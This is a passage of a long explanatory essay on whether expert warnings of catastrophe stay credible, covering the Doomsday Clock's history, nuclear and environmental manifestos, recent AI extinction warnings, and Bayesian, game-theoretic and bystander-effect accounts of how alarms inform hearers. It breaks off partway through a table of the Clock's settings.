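# Can expert alarms about catastrophic risk stay credible over decades?

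## What counts as an expert alarm, and what would it mean for one to be credible?

An expert alarm is a public warning of catastrophe whose force depends on the knowledge or standing of the people who give it. Scientists have issued such alarms since 1945, first about nuclear weapons, then about the environment, and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI). The alarms vary widely in form, as two from 2026 show.

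On 27 January 2026, Alexandra Bell, the head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight (Levy, 2026, *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*). The Bulletin is a nonprofit publisher founded by veterans of the American atomic bomb project, and midnight on its Clock stands for a human-made global catastrophe. The board that sets the Clock described the new position as the closest to catastrophe since the Clock began in 1947 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026, *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement*).

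On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives a figure of over 110 million views, which could come from fewer people because one person can view a post several times.

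Most people who heard either warning could not check it, because they had no way to inspect a nuclear arsenal or an unreleased AI model. They had to decide how far to trust someone who knew more.

### Four kinds of alarm

The Clock is an alarm that is always on, and its keepers reset its level from time to time. So the news each January is whether the hand has moved and which way.

A joint statement is a short text that many experts sign at one moment. The best-known example on AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released in May 2023. It put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the most cited computer scientists in the world and the heads of the leading AI companies (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Joint statements can contain only what all their signers will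 accept, which is one reason they tend to be short and general.

Some experts put a number on the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, as Axios reported. Even an exact-looking probability depends on which event the expert has in mind. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. People often quote the two figures side by side, although they measure different things.

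Coxon's resignation was an insider warning, meaning a warning from someone who works, or has just worked, on the technology. The categories can overlap. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic researching alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), gave both an insider warning and an expert probability in a post that backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent.

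### From the atomic scientists to AI

The warnings that led to the Doomsday Clock were private at first. In June 1945 the physicists James Franck and Leo Szilard and several colleagues on the bomb project sent the US secretary of war the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on people. After that failed, nearly 70 project employees signed a petition against the bomb's use, which also failed. After Hiroshima, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the scientists had formed the Bulletin by September 1945 to inform the public directly, and the Clock appeared on its cover two years later.

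The philosopher Bertrand Russell instead sought a declaration by a few eminent scientists. The response to "Man's Peril", his BBC radio talk on the hydrogen bomb in December 1954, had persuaded him to do so. He wanted signers from both sides of the Cold War so that neither side could dismiss the text as the other's propaganda. Albert Einstein signed on his deathbed, which gave the launch on 9 July 1955 much of its drama, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. Only eleven people signed, and even they could not agree on every word. In footnotes to the published text, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Hermann Muller qualify three of its phrases.

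*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Pugwash reproduces in full, includes an argument for its own credibility. The signers reported that, as far as they could find, experts' views on the danger depended only on how much each expert knew, and not on politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy." If true, this would be a powerful reason to listen. But the signers gave no survey or figures to support it, and people who sign a gloomy manifesto are not a fair sample of people who know about bombs. Some of the scientists Russell invited had declined, and a few of them criticized the manifesto. According to McMaster University, these critics doubted that the struggle between communism and its opponents could end in the way the signers proposed. That is a disagreement about the remedy, and a physicist has no special authority on whether nations can abolish war. Many expert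 alarms share this weakness, because the experts know more about the danger than about how to remove it.

The manifesto led to a 1957 meeting of twenty-two scientists, including seven Americans and three from the Soviet Union, in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. The conferences that grew out of that meeting shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

A much larger appeal of the same kind followed in November 1992, this time about damage to the environment. Some 1,700 scientists signed it, including most living Nobel laureates in the sciences. The physicist Henry Kendall had written it for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, Kendall (1992) wrote that "no more than one or a few decades" remained to avert the threats. Twenty-five years later, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017) issued a "second notice", *World Scientists’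 Warning to Humanity*, with 15,364 signers from 184 countries. A third warning by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, *World scientists’ warning to humanity*, was in press in 2026 and declares a planetary emergency. Its sign-up page, *Endorse the World Scientists’ Warning to Humanity*, listed more than 11,500 verified signatures by the end of October.

The AI statements that began to attract wide notice in 2023 borrow openly from this history. When Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, announced the extinction sentence, he called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built a bomb. The two subjects had begun to merge by July 2026, when a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican called for a halt to both the nuclear and the AI arms race (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

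### Informative, believed, acted on

"Credible" can mean that an alarm deserves belief or that people believe it. Much of the argument over these warnings confuses the two meanings, and also confuses them with whether anyone acts on the warning.

An alarm is informative if experts are more likely to raise it when the danger is high than when it is low, so that hearing it gives people reason to revise their estimate of the danger. This depends on how the experts arrive at their warning, not on how many people hear it. Whether people believe the alarm also depends on what they already think, whom they trust, and what motives they suspect. Whether anyone acts on it depends on people with the power to act, who may have their own reasons for holding back.

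The 1992 warning got so little attention that the question of whether to believe it barely arose. The media "virtually ignored" it, according to *World scientists' warning to humanity* in Peace Magazine, which printed the text a few months later. By contrast, tens of millions of people saw Coxon's posts, and the argument immediately turned to motives. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and many people read Hubinger's supporting post as either a communications blunder or a calculated use of fear as marketing, as Axios reported. Coxon had anticipated the charge and denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt". Senator Bernie Sanders took the warning at face value and promised a bill to pause AI development. None of these reactions is evidence about whether AI is as dangerous as Coxon thinks.

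Inaction does not prove disbelief either. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Clock in January 2026, its board complained that Russia, China, the United States and others had become more aggressive "rather than heed this warning" of the year before. Their leaders may not have believed the warning, but a government can also believe that an arms race is deadly and stay in it because it fears its rivals will not stop. Coxon similarly wrote that his former colleagues at Anthropic understand the stakes but think that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.

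Action is the easiest of the three to measure, and in 2017 Ripple and his colleagues tried to measure it by plotting what had happened to the problems on the 1992 list. Annual carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 62 per cent and the number of oxygen-starved "dead zones" in the sea by 75 per cent, while an index of the abundance of wild vertebrates had fallen by 29 per cent. The main exception was the ozone layer, where emissions of the gases that destroy it had dropped by 68 per cent. Ripple and his colleagues took this as proof that people can change course when they act decisively. It is good evidence for that, but weak evidence that the 1992 warning was effective, because governments had responded to earlier, narrower scientific warnings by signing the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out those gases, in 1987.

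### Keeping score with a smoke alarm

Judging whether an alarm is informative requires a way to score it, which a household smoke alarm can illustrate. Any evening has one of four results. A hit is when the alarm rings and there is a fire, and a miss is when there is a fire but the alarm doesn't ring. A false alarm is when it rings without a fire, usually because of burnt toast, and a correct silence is when there is no fire and it stays quiet. The base rate is how often fires happen in that kitchen, whether or not the alarm rings.

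Suppose there are ten fires in 10,000 evenings, a base rate of one in 1,000. The alarm rings for nine of the fires and on 1% of the evenings without one.

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rings | 9 (hits) | about 100 (false alarms) |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 (miss) | about 9,890 (correct silences) |

The family hears about 109 rings, of which only nine mean fire and the rest are caused by toast. The alarm is still useful, because a ring raises the chance of a fire from one in 1,000 to about one in twelve. Most rings are false alarms because fires are so rare. A less sensitive alarm would bother the family less, but it would probably miss more fires, and most people would rather put up with some noise than lose the house.

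A list of warnings that came to nothing does not by itself show that the people who gave them were unreliable. One also needs to know how often they kept quiet, how often they were right, and how common the disaster is.

### Why catastrophe is a hard case

Anyone can collect these numbers for smoke alarms, but for the catastrophes that scientists warn about, some of the boxes in the table are empty. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and no species has been driven extinct by machines it built, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a base rate for either.

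A long run of years without a catastrophe is only limited evidence of how large the risk was. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1947, the chance of getting through the 79 years to 2026 without one would have been about 45 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been about 92 per cent, so the absence of nuclear war favours the lower figure by only about two to one. It does count heavily against a risk as high as 5 per cent a year, which would have left less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding war for that long. A wide range of risks, from mild to alarming, still fits the record reasonably well.

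Extinction warnings pose a further difficulty because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Anyone looking back over them will find that none has come true so far, whether the danger was slight or severe.

The wording of the warnings makes scoring harder still. The 1955 manifesto claimed only that the worst results were possible, and its prediction that nuclear weapons would be used applied to a future world war, which has not happened. The 1992 warning has a firmer-sounding deadline of "one or a few decades", but on a close reading this was the time left to avert disaster, and no measurement can show when that chance has passed. More than three decades later, the third notice described narrowed margins for correction, but also a decisive period in which choices still matter. Either "a few" was meant loosely enough to cover more than three decades or the 1992 warning was too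 pessimistic, and readers can't tell which from its text.

A self-defeating warning prompts action that prevents the disaster, which makes the warning look mistaken. If a cook hears a smoke alarm and pulls the pan off the stove before a fire starts, a neighbour who noticed only the ringing and the undamaged kitchen would think it was a false alarm. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it deeply unjust to mock alarmists for this. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes.

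Jonas was right about the injustice, but people whose warnings were simply wrong can also claim to have prevented a disaster. To tell the cases apart, one has to name what people did because of the warning and show that it reduced the danger. This is possible for ozone, because there was a treaty and then a measured fall in the gases it covers. It is only partly possible for the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. McMaster University credits the Pugwash movement with a crucial role in the talks behind the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But there are other explanations for why the world has avoided nuclear war since 1955, including each side's fear of retaliation and luck, and we can't know what would have happened without the manifesto.

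Finally, a danger that lasts for generations needs a source of warnings that lasts as long. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the Clock until his death in 1973. A board of 18 members and a chair now decides, according to the University of Chicago. This arrangement has kept the warning going, and in 2026 a South Korean university system awarded the Bulletin a peace prize for its 80 years of work (Pope, 2026, *The Bulletin to be awarded the Miwon Peace Prize*). But the founders' authority came largely from having helped to build the bomb, and they could not pass that on. An Associated Press report on the January setting, published in Newsday (2026), described the Bulletin as "a science-oriented advocacy group".

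Successors also inherit the old texts and may disagree with parts of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists still hosts the 1992 warning, but under a note that rejects its emphasis on population growth as "deeply problematic" and rooted in colonialism and racism. The 2017 notice, whose signers also saw themselves as heirs to the 1992 warning, kept that emphasis and advised people to have fewer children.

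## When does a warning tell its hearers something they did not know?

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change beliefs, shows how far an informative alarm should move the people who hear it. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so that a probability of 1 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds of danger after the alarm = odds of danger before the alarm × likelihood ratio

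The likelihood ratio is how much more often the alarm sounds when danger is high than when it is low. Suppose that one year in a hundred is dangerous, meaning that disaster will come unless people act, and that experts sound the alarm in 90 per cent of dangerous years and 10 per cent of safe ones. The ratio is then 9. Multiplying the initial odds of danger, 1 to 99, by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 per cent. Someone who hears this fairly good alarm should still think the year is probably safe, but should consider danger about eight times as likely as before.

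Silence is informative too. These experts stay quiet in 10 per cent of dangerous years and 90 per cent of safe ones, so their silence lowers the probability of danger that year from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose the experts sound the alarm every year. The ratio is then 1, and the hearer's estimate stays at 1 per cent. This holds even if the experts are sincere and well informed, because nobody can tell their warning in a dangerous year from their warning in a safe one. The Doomsday Clock almost always signals alarm, so hearers can learn something new only from where its hand stands and which way it moves.

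The same alarm should also leave people with different beliefs if they started with different beliefs. After an alarm with a ratio of 9, someone who started at 0.1 per cent should move to just under 1 per cent, while someone who started at 20 per cent should move to 69 per cent. Both have responded correctly, even though the gap between them has grown much wider.

Adding more experts helps only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Two independent alarms, each with a ratio of 9, would raise a 1 per cent probability to 45 per cent. If the second group had only repeated the first group's alarm, the probability would stay at 8 per cent, the same as after one alarm. Most joint statements fall between these cases, and a thousand signatures from people who have read the same few papers are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgements.

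Nobody knows the true ratio for warnings about nuclear war or AI. But the arithmetic shows that the question to ask about an expert's warning is whether she would have given the same one in a safe year.

### When is a warning worth giving?

An expert alarm, like a smoke alarm, can be worth acting on even if it is usually wrong. Let p be the probability of disaster, L the loss that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting. People who act pay C whether or not the danger was real. People who do nothing pay nothing in a safe year and L in a dangerous one, which averages out at p × L. So acting is the better choice when

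p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If the loss from a disaster (L) is 100 times the cost of guarding against it (C), people should act whenever its probability is above 1 per cent. No disaster would follow about 99 in 100 of the warnings given right at that threshold, but experts would still have been right to give all of them.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this rule to explain why the body's defences, such as panic, pain and coughing, so often seem excessive. Suppose you hear a noise that could be a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, it is worth running whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of such flights will be false alarms, but that holds only for noises right at the threshold. The overall share would be lower because some noises are much more likely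 to be lions. The principle also explains why doctors can often suppress these defences safely, but occasionally with terrible results, such as pneumonia in a patient whose cough was suppressed after surgery. Similarly, a government that ignored every expert alarm might have many good years before a very bad one.

The rule is harder to apply to catastrophes than to lions. Nesse's version assumes that the response gives complete protection. If a treaty or a pause in AI development would remove only a tenth of the danger, L is a tenth as large and the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The cost of acting may also be very large, and people who reject an alarm often disagree with the experts about C rather than p. If L is the extinction of humanity, it can be so large that almost any probability justifies acting. Nearly every warning then passes, including those based on poor evidence,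 so the rule no longer helps anyone choose among them.

A low threshold for warning also makes each alarm less informative. The table below covers 10,000 imaginary years, of which 100 are dangerous. The experts have the same evidence throughout, and only their threshold changes.

| When experts warn | Share of dangerous years with an alarm | Share of safe years with an alarm | Misses | False alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm |
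|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 50% | 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| On fair evidence | 90% | 10% | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| On slight evidence | 99% | 50% | 1 | 4,950 | 2% |
| Every year | 100% | 100% | 0 | 9,900 | 1% |

If people act on every alarm and L is 100 times C, the overall cost is lowest when experts warn on fair evidence. If L is 1,000 times C, it is lowest when they warn on slight evidence, although they then raise a false alarm in half of all safe years and each alarm only raises a hearer's estimate of the risk from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. So experts guarding against an enormous loss can be right to give warnings that tell people very little they did not know. This calculation assumes that people will still respond after thousands of false alarms, and only studies of real behaviour can settle whether they will.

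Nesse notes that the more clearly signs of danger stand out from the noise, the fewer false alarms it takes to stay equally safe. Weapons inspections and tests of AI models can make those signs clearer, which changing the threshold for raising an alarm cannot do.

### Why do hearers discount an expert who always wants more concern?

In the calculation so far, experts and hearers have the same things to lose, but in practice they often don't. Biologists study a similar problem in animals that eavesdrop on other species' alarm calls. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models a caller that decides whether to flee and call by weighing the chance that one of its own predators is near against the energy and feeding time it would lose. An eavesdropper with different predators and needs has to allow for that. People who hear a researcher call for a halt to AI development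 may similarly suspect that she would lose less from a halt than they would, or that she worries more than they do.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a well-informed sender's interests differ somewhat from the receiver's, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth.

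Suppose the danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and the hearers think every level equally likely. They want their response to match the danger, while the expert always wants a response 10 points stronger. If they took her figures at face value, she would add 10 to each one. Once they learned to subtract 10, she would add 20, and before long her figures would be meaningless.

But she can still tell her hearers roughly how great the danger is. Suppose she says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above, and they respond to each word with the middle of its range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the danger is 30, she would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either response. She does better by saying "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above, so she has no reason to mislead them.

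With a bias of 10 points, at most two distinct messages can work. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, a general theorem shows that every game of this kind has a maximum number of distinct messages. In this example, a bias of 2 points would allow five, while a bias of 25 points or more would allow only one, which would convey no information.

The expert in the example never lies, but her hearers discount her anyway. She has no word stronger than "high" for a danger of 95, because she would be tempted to use it at 60 as well. An expert with the opposite bias, who always wanted a response 10 points weaker, would say "high" only above 70, and hearers would respond as if the danger were 85. So the same word deserves more weight from someone who is reluctant to say it. People argue so much about the motives of AI company executives who warn about AI because they can't agree whether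 those executives are biased toward overstating the danger or understating it.

Crawford and Sobel also showed that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. If their interests match completely, the sender can reveal everything she knows, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*. If their interests are directly opposed, the talk is "babbling", the game theorist's word for messages that hearers do best to ignore. A sender who wants the same action whatever the truth cannot convey anything either, so a campaigner who would call for a halt to AI at any level of danger cannot inform hearers about how great the danger is, however much she knows. Most experts are somewhere in between, which fits the view in Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) that economists are wrong to assume either that informal talk generally works or that it is never credible.

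### Reputation and sacrifice

Hearers can check some warnings, so those warnings aren't cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists have mostly studied two extremes on a continuum, one in which a sender can lie freely and one in which she can withhold information but cannot lie. Warnings about the ozone layer are easier to check than warnings about an unreleased AI model, because anyone can look up ozone measurements but very few people can inspect the model.

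When hearers can't check today's warning, they can look at earlier ones. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In his theory, people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Suppose hearers think an adviser is equally likely to be reliable, with reports that are always accurate, or careless, with reports that are accurate only 60 per cent of the time. If her first five reports are all accurate, they should be about 93 per cent sure that she is reliable.

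Weather forecasters can build a reputation for accuracy quickly because they find out every day whether they were right. This is harder for people who warn about catastrophe, because decades can pass before anyone can check the result. Scientists can build a reputation on smaller questions, such as what an AI system will be able to do next year, but hearers then have to decide how much to rely on that record when judging the chance of extinction.

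Sobel also described how an adviser who secretly wants to mislead people has a reason to be honest for years and then "cash in" on that reputation by deceiving them when the stakes are high enough. Suspicious hearers can therefore see a good record as preparation for a deception, and they have the most reason to when a great deal depends on the warning.

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not believe the message. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with a model of the job market in which employers can take a degree as a sign of ability, because studying is harder for less able people. Koessler (2008), in lecture slides also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, distinguishes this kind of signalling from cheap talk, which has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs. Suppose that being believed is worth 50 to a sincere expert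 who wants to prevent a disaster, and 20 to someone who only wants attention. An act that costs 30 is worthwhile only for the sincere expert, so hearers can use it to tell the two apart. A researcher who forfeits shares by resigning could be sending such a signal.

The sacrifice doesn't have to achieve anything in itself. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) built on earlier work showing that senders can sometimes communicate more if they can destroy some of their own money as well as talk.

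Costly signals are evidence of sincerity but not of accuracy. Members of doomsday sects have given away their savings before a predicted end of the world that never came. If an expert is already clearly sincere, her hearers learn little from a sacrifice and still have to ask how she came to her belief.

### The other thing an alarm can do

People sometimes have all the evidence they need and still do nothing. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. They also tested eight groups of three ordinary participants, and in five of the groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make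 them cough. If each participant had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups.

Participants who stayed put told the psychologists they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

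Each of them could see that the others were calm, and seems to have taken this as a sign of safety. The others' calm would have been good evidence if they had judged the smoke for themselves. But if everyone is calm because everyone else is, their calm is about as likely when there is danger as when there is none, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Later research suggests that other people do not always have this effect. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes a meta-analysis in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make people more likely to step in. It also describes a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which bystanders intervened in nine out of ten incidents of public violence. But a street fight is much easier to recognize than smoke from a vent, and most of the dangers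 that experts warn about are hard to recognize, like the smoke.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, built an influential argument on the smoke experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He points out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. Yet he thinks people find it easier to leave when the alarm rings, because it creates common knowledge: everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Nobody then has to worry about looking foolish by getting up.

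If he is right, an alarm can be useful even when it contains no news about the danger. Suppose most people in an office privately think that a risk is serious, but each assumes she is the only one. They would learn nothing about the risk from a statement signed by half the staff, but they would learn that many of their colleagues share their view, and they could start to discuss it openly. Joint statements can do this better than private briefings because everyone can see who has signed.

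Yudkowsky's main claim is that no such moment will come for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He expects signs, but "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

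He also argues that experts can't tell when a breakthrough is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. To someone who doesn't yet know how to solve a problem, it feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty, and anyone outside the leading project knows even less.

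At one conference, Yudkowsky questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He took this as evidence that their confidence about the distant future did not come from a worked-out model of progress. He argued that no sign will ever settle how far off AGI is, so people who are waiting for one should start work now.

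His prediction about milestones has held up fairly well. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has now passed several tests that people had proposed as signs of AGI, such as creating art and driving cars, and none of them persuaded most people that AGI was imminent.

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, agrees that embarrassment can hold people back but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing, and the person sitting with actors still didn't leave. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly once a fire warden in a vest told them to go. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly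 wanted to finish their meals.

Grace acknowledges that this evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it weakens the common-knowledge theory. If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, a ringing alarm can't assure them that everyone agrees it is time to leave. Grace thinks real alarms help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, and giving a cautious person a reason to cite for leaving other than her own fear. In schools and other large institutions, they also show that someone in authority wants everyone out.

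She also thinks that societies usually come to take a danger seriously gradually, as when one person mentions a smell, another agrees, and someone goes to look. As far as she can tell, concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering spread this way, from a few worried scientists to many, without any single event that convinced everyone. Evidence keeps arriving, and each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, so she thinks people don't have to choose between acting at once and waiting forever.

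She also isn't sure that groups are always too relaxed. A group may have good reason to be calmer than a frightened individual, and once a fear has become a sign of belonging to a political side, people on that side may feel pressure to exaggerate it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that Yudkowsky would probably agree that natural fire alarms are rare, and that their rarity is the problem. This is fair, because gradual concern is enough only if it grows faster than the danger. People had years to argue about the ozone layer, but Grace herself suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late.

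But her more important point for expert alarms is that people build fire alarms. Somebody decided how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings before there was any fire, when they could think calmly and didn't risk looking scared. She suggests that Stephen Hawking's public warnings about AI were arguably more like a fire alarm than any technical advance was, because he took responsibility for the judgement and others could cite him. She recommends choosing measurable thresholds for AI ahead of time, getting respected authorities to agree on the precautions that should follow, and publishing how close the technology is to reaching them.

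Without that preparation, it is hard for anyone to know what to do when an alarm sounds. In 2022 a forum user called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm" about AI. The post, now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, opens with an apology. The author calls the post rash, admits that it had no clearly defined goals, and invites readers to adjust how much they trust the author's opinions in future. The author retracted the call to sound the alarm but not the estimate of how likely human-level AI was.

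## How is the Doomsday Clock set, and what has it said since 1947?

The Doomsday Clock began as a drawing for a magazine cover. In 1947 the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists were turning their newsletter into a magazine and hoped to reach a wider audience. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, they wanted something like the flashy covers of *Life* but had little money. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to Alexander Langsdorf, a physicist who had worked on the bomb project, agreed to design the cover of the June issue without pay.

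She first thought of using the letter U, for uranium, CNN (2018) reported. After listening to the scientists argue about what they had built, she found their urgency more compelling and instead drew the hands of a clock counting down to midnight. She put the minute hand at seven minutes to midnight only because it looked right on the page. The Bulletin's timeline, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, quotes her as saying that it "suited my eye".

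The first setting, seven minutes to midnight in 1947, was not based on an estimate of danger, and five or nine minutes might have done just as well. Because every later setting is a change from that starting point, nobody can convert the time on the Clock into a probability or a number of years.

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, first moved the Clock's hand in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He consulted his colleagues and set it at three minutes to midnight. They told Americans not to expect bombs to fall within a month or a year, but thought Americans had "reason to be deeply alarmed". Four years later, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, the editors moved the Clock to two minutes and were much less guarded. They wrote that only a few more swings of the pendulum remained before atomic explosions would "strike midnight for Western civilization".

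Rabinowitch later explained that he meant the Clock to reflect "basic changes in the level of continuous danger" in the nuclear age, not "the ups and downs of the international power struggle". On this view, a treaty or a new nuclear power is a reason to move the hand, but a crisis that passes in two weeks may not be. He left the Clock at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

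### From one editor to a board

Rabinowitch was a scientist fluent in Russian and a leader of the international disarmament movement, according to an old Bulletin FAQ that the peace research network TRANSCEND reposted. He took advice from many people but decided himself where to set the clock.

After Eugene Rabinowitch died in 1973, the Bulletin's board of directors took over setting the Clock. In 2008 a vote split it into a Governing Board and a Science and Security Board. The Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page lists setting the Clock first among that board's duties. A version of the page from about 2024 names a physicist who studies gravitational waves as the chair. Other members included Susan Solomon, who helped explain the hole in the ozone layer, a retired air force general, and specialists in nuclear policy, biodefence and cybersecurity. None of their biographies mentions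 research on AI, although one of the board's jobs is to put the Bulletin in touch with outside experts.

The board also consults a Board of Sponsors, whose Nobel laureates give the Clock some of its authority. The sponsors included 18 laureates in 2007 and eight by January 2026.

CNN reported in 2018 that the Science and Security Board met each June and November to discuss world events, then announced its decision in January. One of the people involved told the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, that they ask whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than a year before, and also compare the present with earlier years. The interviewee said it is "really hard" to balance dangers as different as nuclear war and climate change.

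Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin before Alexandra Bell, called the Clock's time a judgement in a 2021 interview, which Esquire republished as *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026). She said the Bulletin asks its experts to do something "very, very uncomfortable", which is to set aside all nuance and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. A leading climate scientist probably knows very little about neurology, she said, so the Bulletin needs experts from every field available to debate the issues together. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, she explained that nobody gets the time by feeding data into a computer.

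The answer to this question determines which way the hand moves, but not how far. If the board agrees that things are worse, it still has to choose between one second and thirty. According to the Bulletin, the directors debated "vigorously" how far back to move the hand in 1991, as the Cold War ended. They settled on 17 minutes to midnight, which wasn't on Langsdorf's original design because she had drawn only part of the dial. The Bulletin describes the change as a symbol of the euphoria many people felt at having survived 45 years without a nuclear war. This suggests that the size of a move can reflect a mood as well as an assessment of risk.

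An editor then puts the board's reasons into words. Mecklin (2020), the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, wrote the *2020 Doomsday Clock statement*, which includes a note of thanks crediting him with giving the board's ideas their "strongest possible articulation". Readers therefore get the best case for the setting, but not the range of opinion behind it. The 2026 statement, for example, reports no vote and no dissent. A unanimous decision would be better evidence of danger than a ten-to-eight split, but outsiders can't tell which occurred.

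### All 27 moves

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 27 changes to the Clock since it first appeared, 19 towards midnight and eight away from it.

| Year | Time to midnight | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 min | (start) | Langsdorf liked how it looked |
| 1949 | 3 min | 4 min closer | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 min | 1 min closer | US and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
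| 1960 | 7 min | 5 min back | Superpowers avoid direct clashes; their scientists meet |
| 1963 | 12 min | 5 min back | Treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1968 | 7 min | 5 min closer | Regional wars; France and China have the bomb |
| 1969 | 10 min | 3 min back | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1972 | 12 min | 2 min back | US-Soviet treaties on missiles and missile defence |
| 1974 | 9 min | 3 min closer | First Indian nuclear test |
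| 1980 | 7 min | 2 min closer | Arms talks make no headway |
| 1981 | 4 min | 3 min closer | War in Afghanistan; harder US nuclear policy |
| 1984 | 3 min | 1 min closer | US-Soviet dialogue almost stops |
| 1988 | 6 min | 3 min back | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles |
| 1990 | 10 min | 4 min back | Soviet-backed governments fall in Eastern Europe |
| 1991 | 17 min | 7 min back | START treaty and other deep nuclear cuts |
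| 1995 | 14 min | 3 min closer | Poorly guarded nuclear sites; fears about Russia |
| 1998 | 9 min | 5 min closer | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
| 2002 | 7 min | 2 min closer | US rejects arms treaties; fear of nuclear terrorism |
| 2007 | 5 min | 2 min closer | North Korean nuclear test; climate change |
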